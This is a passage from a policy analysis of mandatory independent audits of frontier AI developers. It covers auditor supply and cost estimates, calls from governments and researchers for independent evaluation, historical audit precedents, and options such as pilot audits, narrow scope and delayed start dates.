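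An auditor could use these documents to plan a competent check of whether Larkfield ran its two safeguard tests, but not to determine whether a filter that lets through 3% of attacks is good enough.

### Who could do the work, and what would it cost?

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the best-known are small nonprofits. They know how to test models, but few have experience auditing a company's compliance. Large accounting firms have that experience but lack expertise in frontier AI. The Malackowskis expect these firms to hire technical staff easily but struggle to fit that expertise into their audit methods.

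They also argue that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers, and that Illinois forbids these relationships. The Act bans financial interests, so an unpaid research project would not necessarily disqualify an evaluator. Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers.

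Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute wants to make auditing possible and run pilots but does not aim to become the industry's auditor. The field therefore cannot count on AVERI, its best-known advocate, to supply many audits.

No official count of qualified auditors exists, and no company appears to have published the price of a full frontier audit, but available figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. The team that Apollo Research is placing inside OpenAI has six people for four months, according to thezvi. That equals two years of work by one person, which would cost about $930,000 at AVERI's rate. Apollo's assessment covers only one risk. If a full audit took three times as much work, it would cost about $2.8 million, plus computing.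 METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its Hugging Face investigation alone.

| | One developer | Fifteen developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff needed for a year | 6 | 90 |
| Approximate cost | $2.8 million | $42 million |
| Cost as a share of $500 million in revenue | 0.6% | |
| Cost as a share of $50 billion in revenue | 0.006% | |

The chairs of the EU's code expected at most fifteen providers to have systemic-risk duties. The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but cost still seems a weak reason to delay. Finding ninety specialists would be harder than covering the cost, because they would be a large share of a field made up of small organisations, and some would have to leave research or model testing. A law that reserved specialists for difficult technical questions and let accountants check dates and signatures would need fewer.

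### Researchers and governments ask for independent evaluation

The letter that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed in September 2026 also called for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The letter is evidence that many people in the field consider current practice inadequate. But as reported, it called for standards and better terms from companies, so it does not settle whether a legal mandate should come first.

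The same month, a group of governments issued a joint statement. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for three things:

- companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation
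- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification

Finland's copy of the statement, dated 21 September, lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The statement stayed open for more signatures, and Finland's foreign ministry says support later grew to nearly 30 countries. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, had not joined.

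The statement does not commit any government to pass a law. It uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies about evaluation before release, which need not include an audit of how a company manages risk. Signatories could still use their markets as leverage. Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could together persuade the largest developers to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy thought an international framework would be very difficult without an American one first.

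### Did other professions have standards before a mandate?

Advocates often argue that audits of other industries also started before the auditing profession was ready. The Malackowskis cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. The story is broadly right, but a mandate did not create the profession in this case. Insurers paid for the early testing because fires cost them money. Insurers, engineers and others agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, and many cities later wrote it into law. Federal rules did not require independently approved electrical equipment in workplaces until the 1970s.

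Testing and standards therefore came decades before the federal mandate. This supports waiting to require audits, but electrical testers had two advantages that AI auditors lack. They could test a lamp or a wire many times on a bench, and fires were common enough for insurers to see which products caused them. AI auditors have no similar record of catastrophes to learn from.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the German inspection bodies known as TÜV to argue for creating trusted institutions before the first disaster. But the paper also says that entrepreneurs founded the first of these bodies after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865. TÜV is therefore a better example of a voluntary response to an accident than of action taken before one.

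The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 are closer to what Illinois has done. With these laws, Congress greatly increased demand for an auditing profession that already existed. New York had licensed accountants since 1896, and most companies on the New York Stock Exchange hired auditors before the federal government required it. The Malackowskis credit Congress with too much when they write that the laws built a profession, "with independence rules, documented methodology and an engagement partner that signs".

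Financial auditing methods were still poor in 1938, when investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars of inventory. Its auditors had not gone to look at the goods, and normal practice did not require them to. The profession made such checks standard in 1939 and adopted a general set of auditing standards in 1948. American audit firms did not have to disclose the name of the partner in charge of an audit until 2017.

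The history of the securities laws shows that a mandate can come before good standards and that a profession can improve under it, but also that improvement can take 15 years and require a scandal. Legislators who require AI audits now should plan how to find bad ones. Otherwise, an accident involving an AI model might be what exposes them, as the McKesson & Robbins scandal exposed weak audits in accounting.

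### Ways to start before the field is ready

**A delayed start** gives auditors time to hire and train staff. Illinois chose January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed its law. But a distant requirement is easy to cancel, as SB 53's was. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller public companies to have auditors check their internal controls, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. A delay is also wasted if nobody has to write standards in the meantime, as in Illinois.

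**Pilot audits** show what is practical. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 without seeing the model's weights or letting Google see the test questions. Both sides approved the code, and their encrypted files were then brought together inside a secure part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

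The pilot also had weaknesses. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the secure system was genuine. The pilot tested one small model rather than auditing the company, and nobody published a score. Apollo has suggested that outsiders examining how developers train models could start with an outdated training run, which would put fewer secrets at risk. In voluntary pilots, companies may choose flattering subjects and then treat the terms they negotiated as normal practice.

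Starting with limited assurance would cost less and need fewer experts, but the auditor could miss a breach. Larkfield's auditor might read the release checklist, see that someone had ticked both safeguard tests, and report that nothing suggested a breach. An auditor seeking reasonable assurance would open the logs and could find that the second test never happened. A temporary lower level can also become permanent. In 2022, the EU required limited assurance for companies' sustainability reports and planned a possible move to reasonable assurance. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping that move.

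**A narrow initial scope** would focus auditors on questions they can answer well, such as whether tests preceded releases and who can copy a model's weights. It would do less to improve safeguards, and Larkfield might move staff from unaudited work to audited work. Its customers might also mistake a narrow audit for a complete one, so the audit report's title and first paragraph should state what the auditor did not examine.

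The power to update audit criteria would let an agency replace a test that no longer works for newer models. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. But the agency could weaken a criterion under pressure from developers, and frequent changes would make audits from different years hard to compare. The agency should have to publish its reasons and give notice, except when a test has become dangerously misleading.

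These approaches work better together. A law could begin with a narrow audit of facts at reasonable assurance, since opening a test log is not much harder than reading a checklist. At the same time, it could require the largest developers to take part in pilot reviews of their safeguards, with the agency choosing the subjects. The law should also set a date for full reviews to start automatically unless legislators publicly vote to postpone them.
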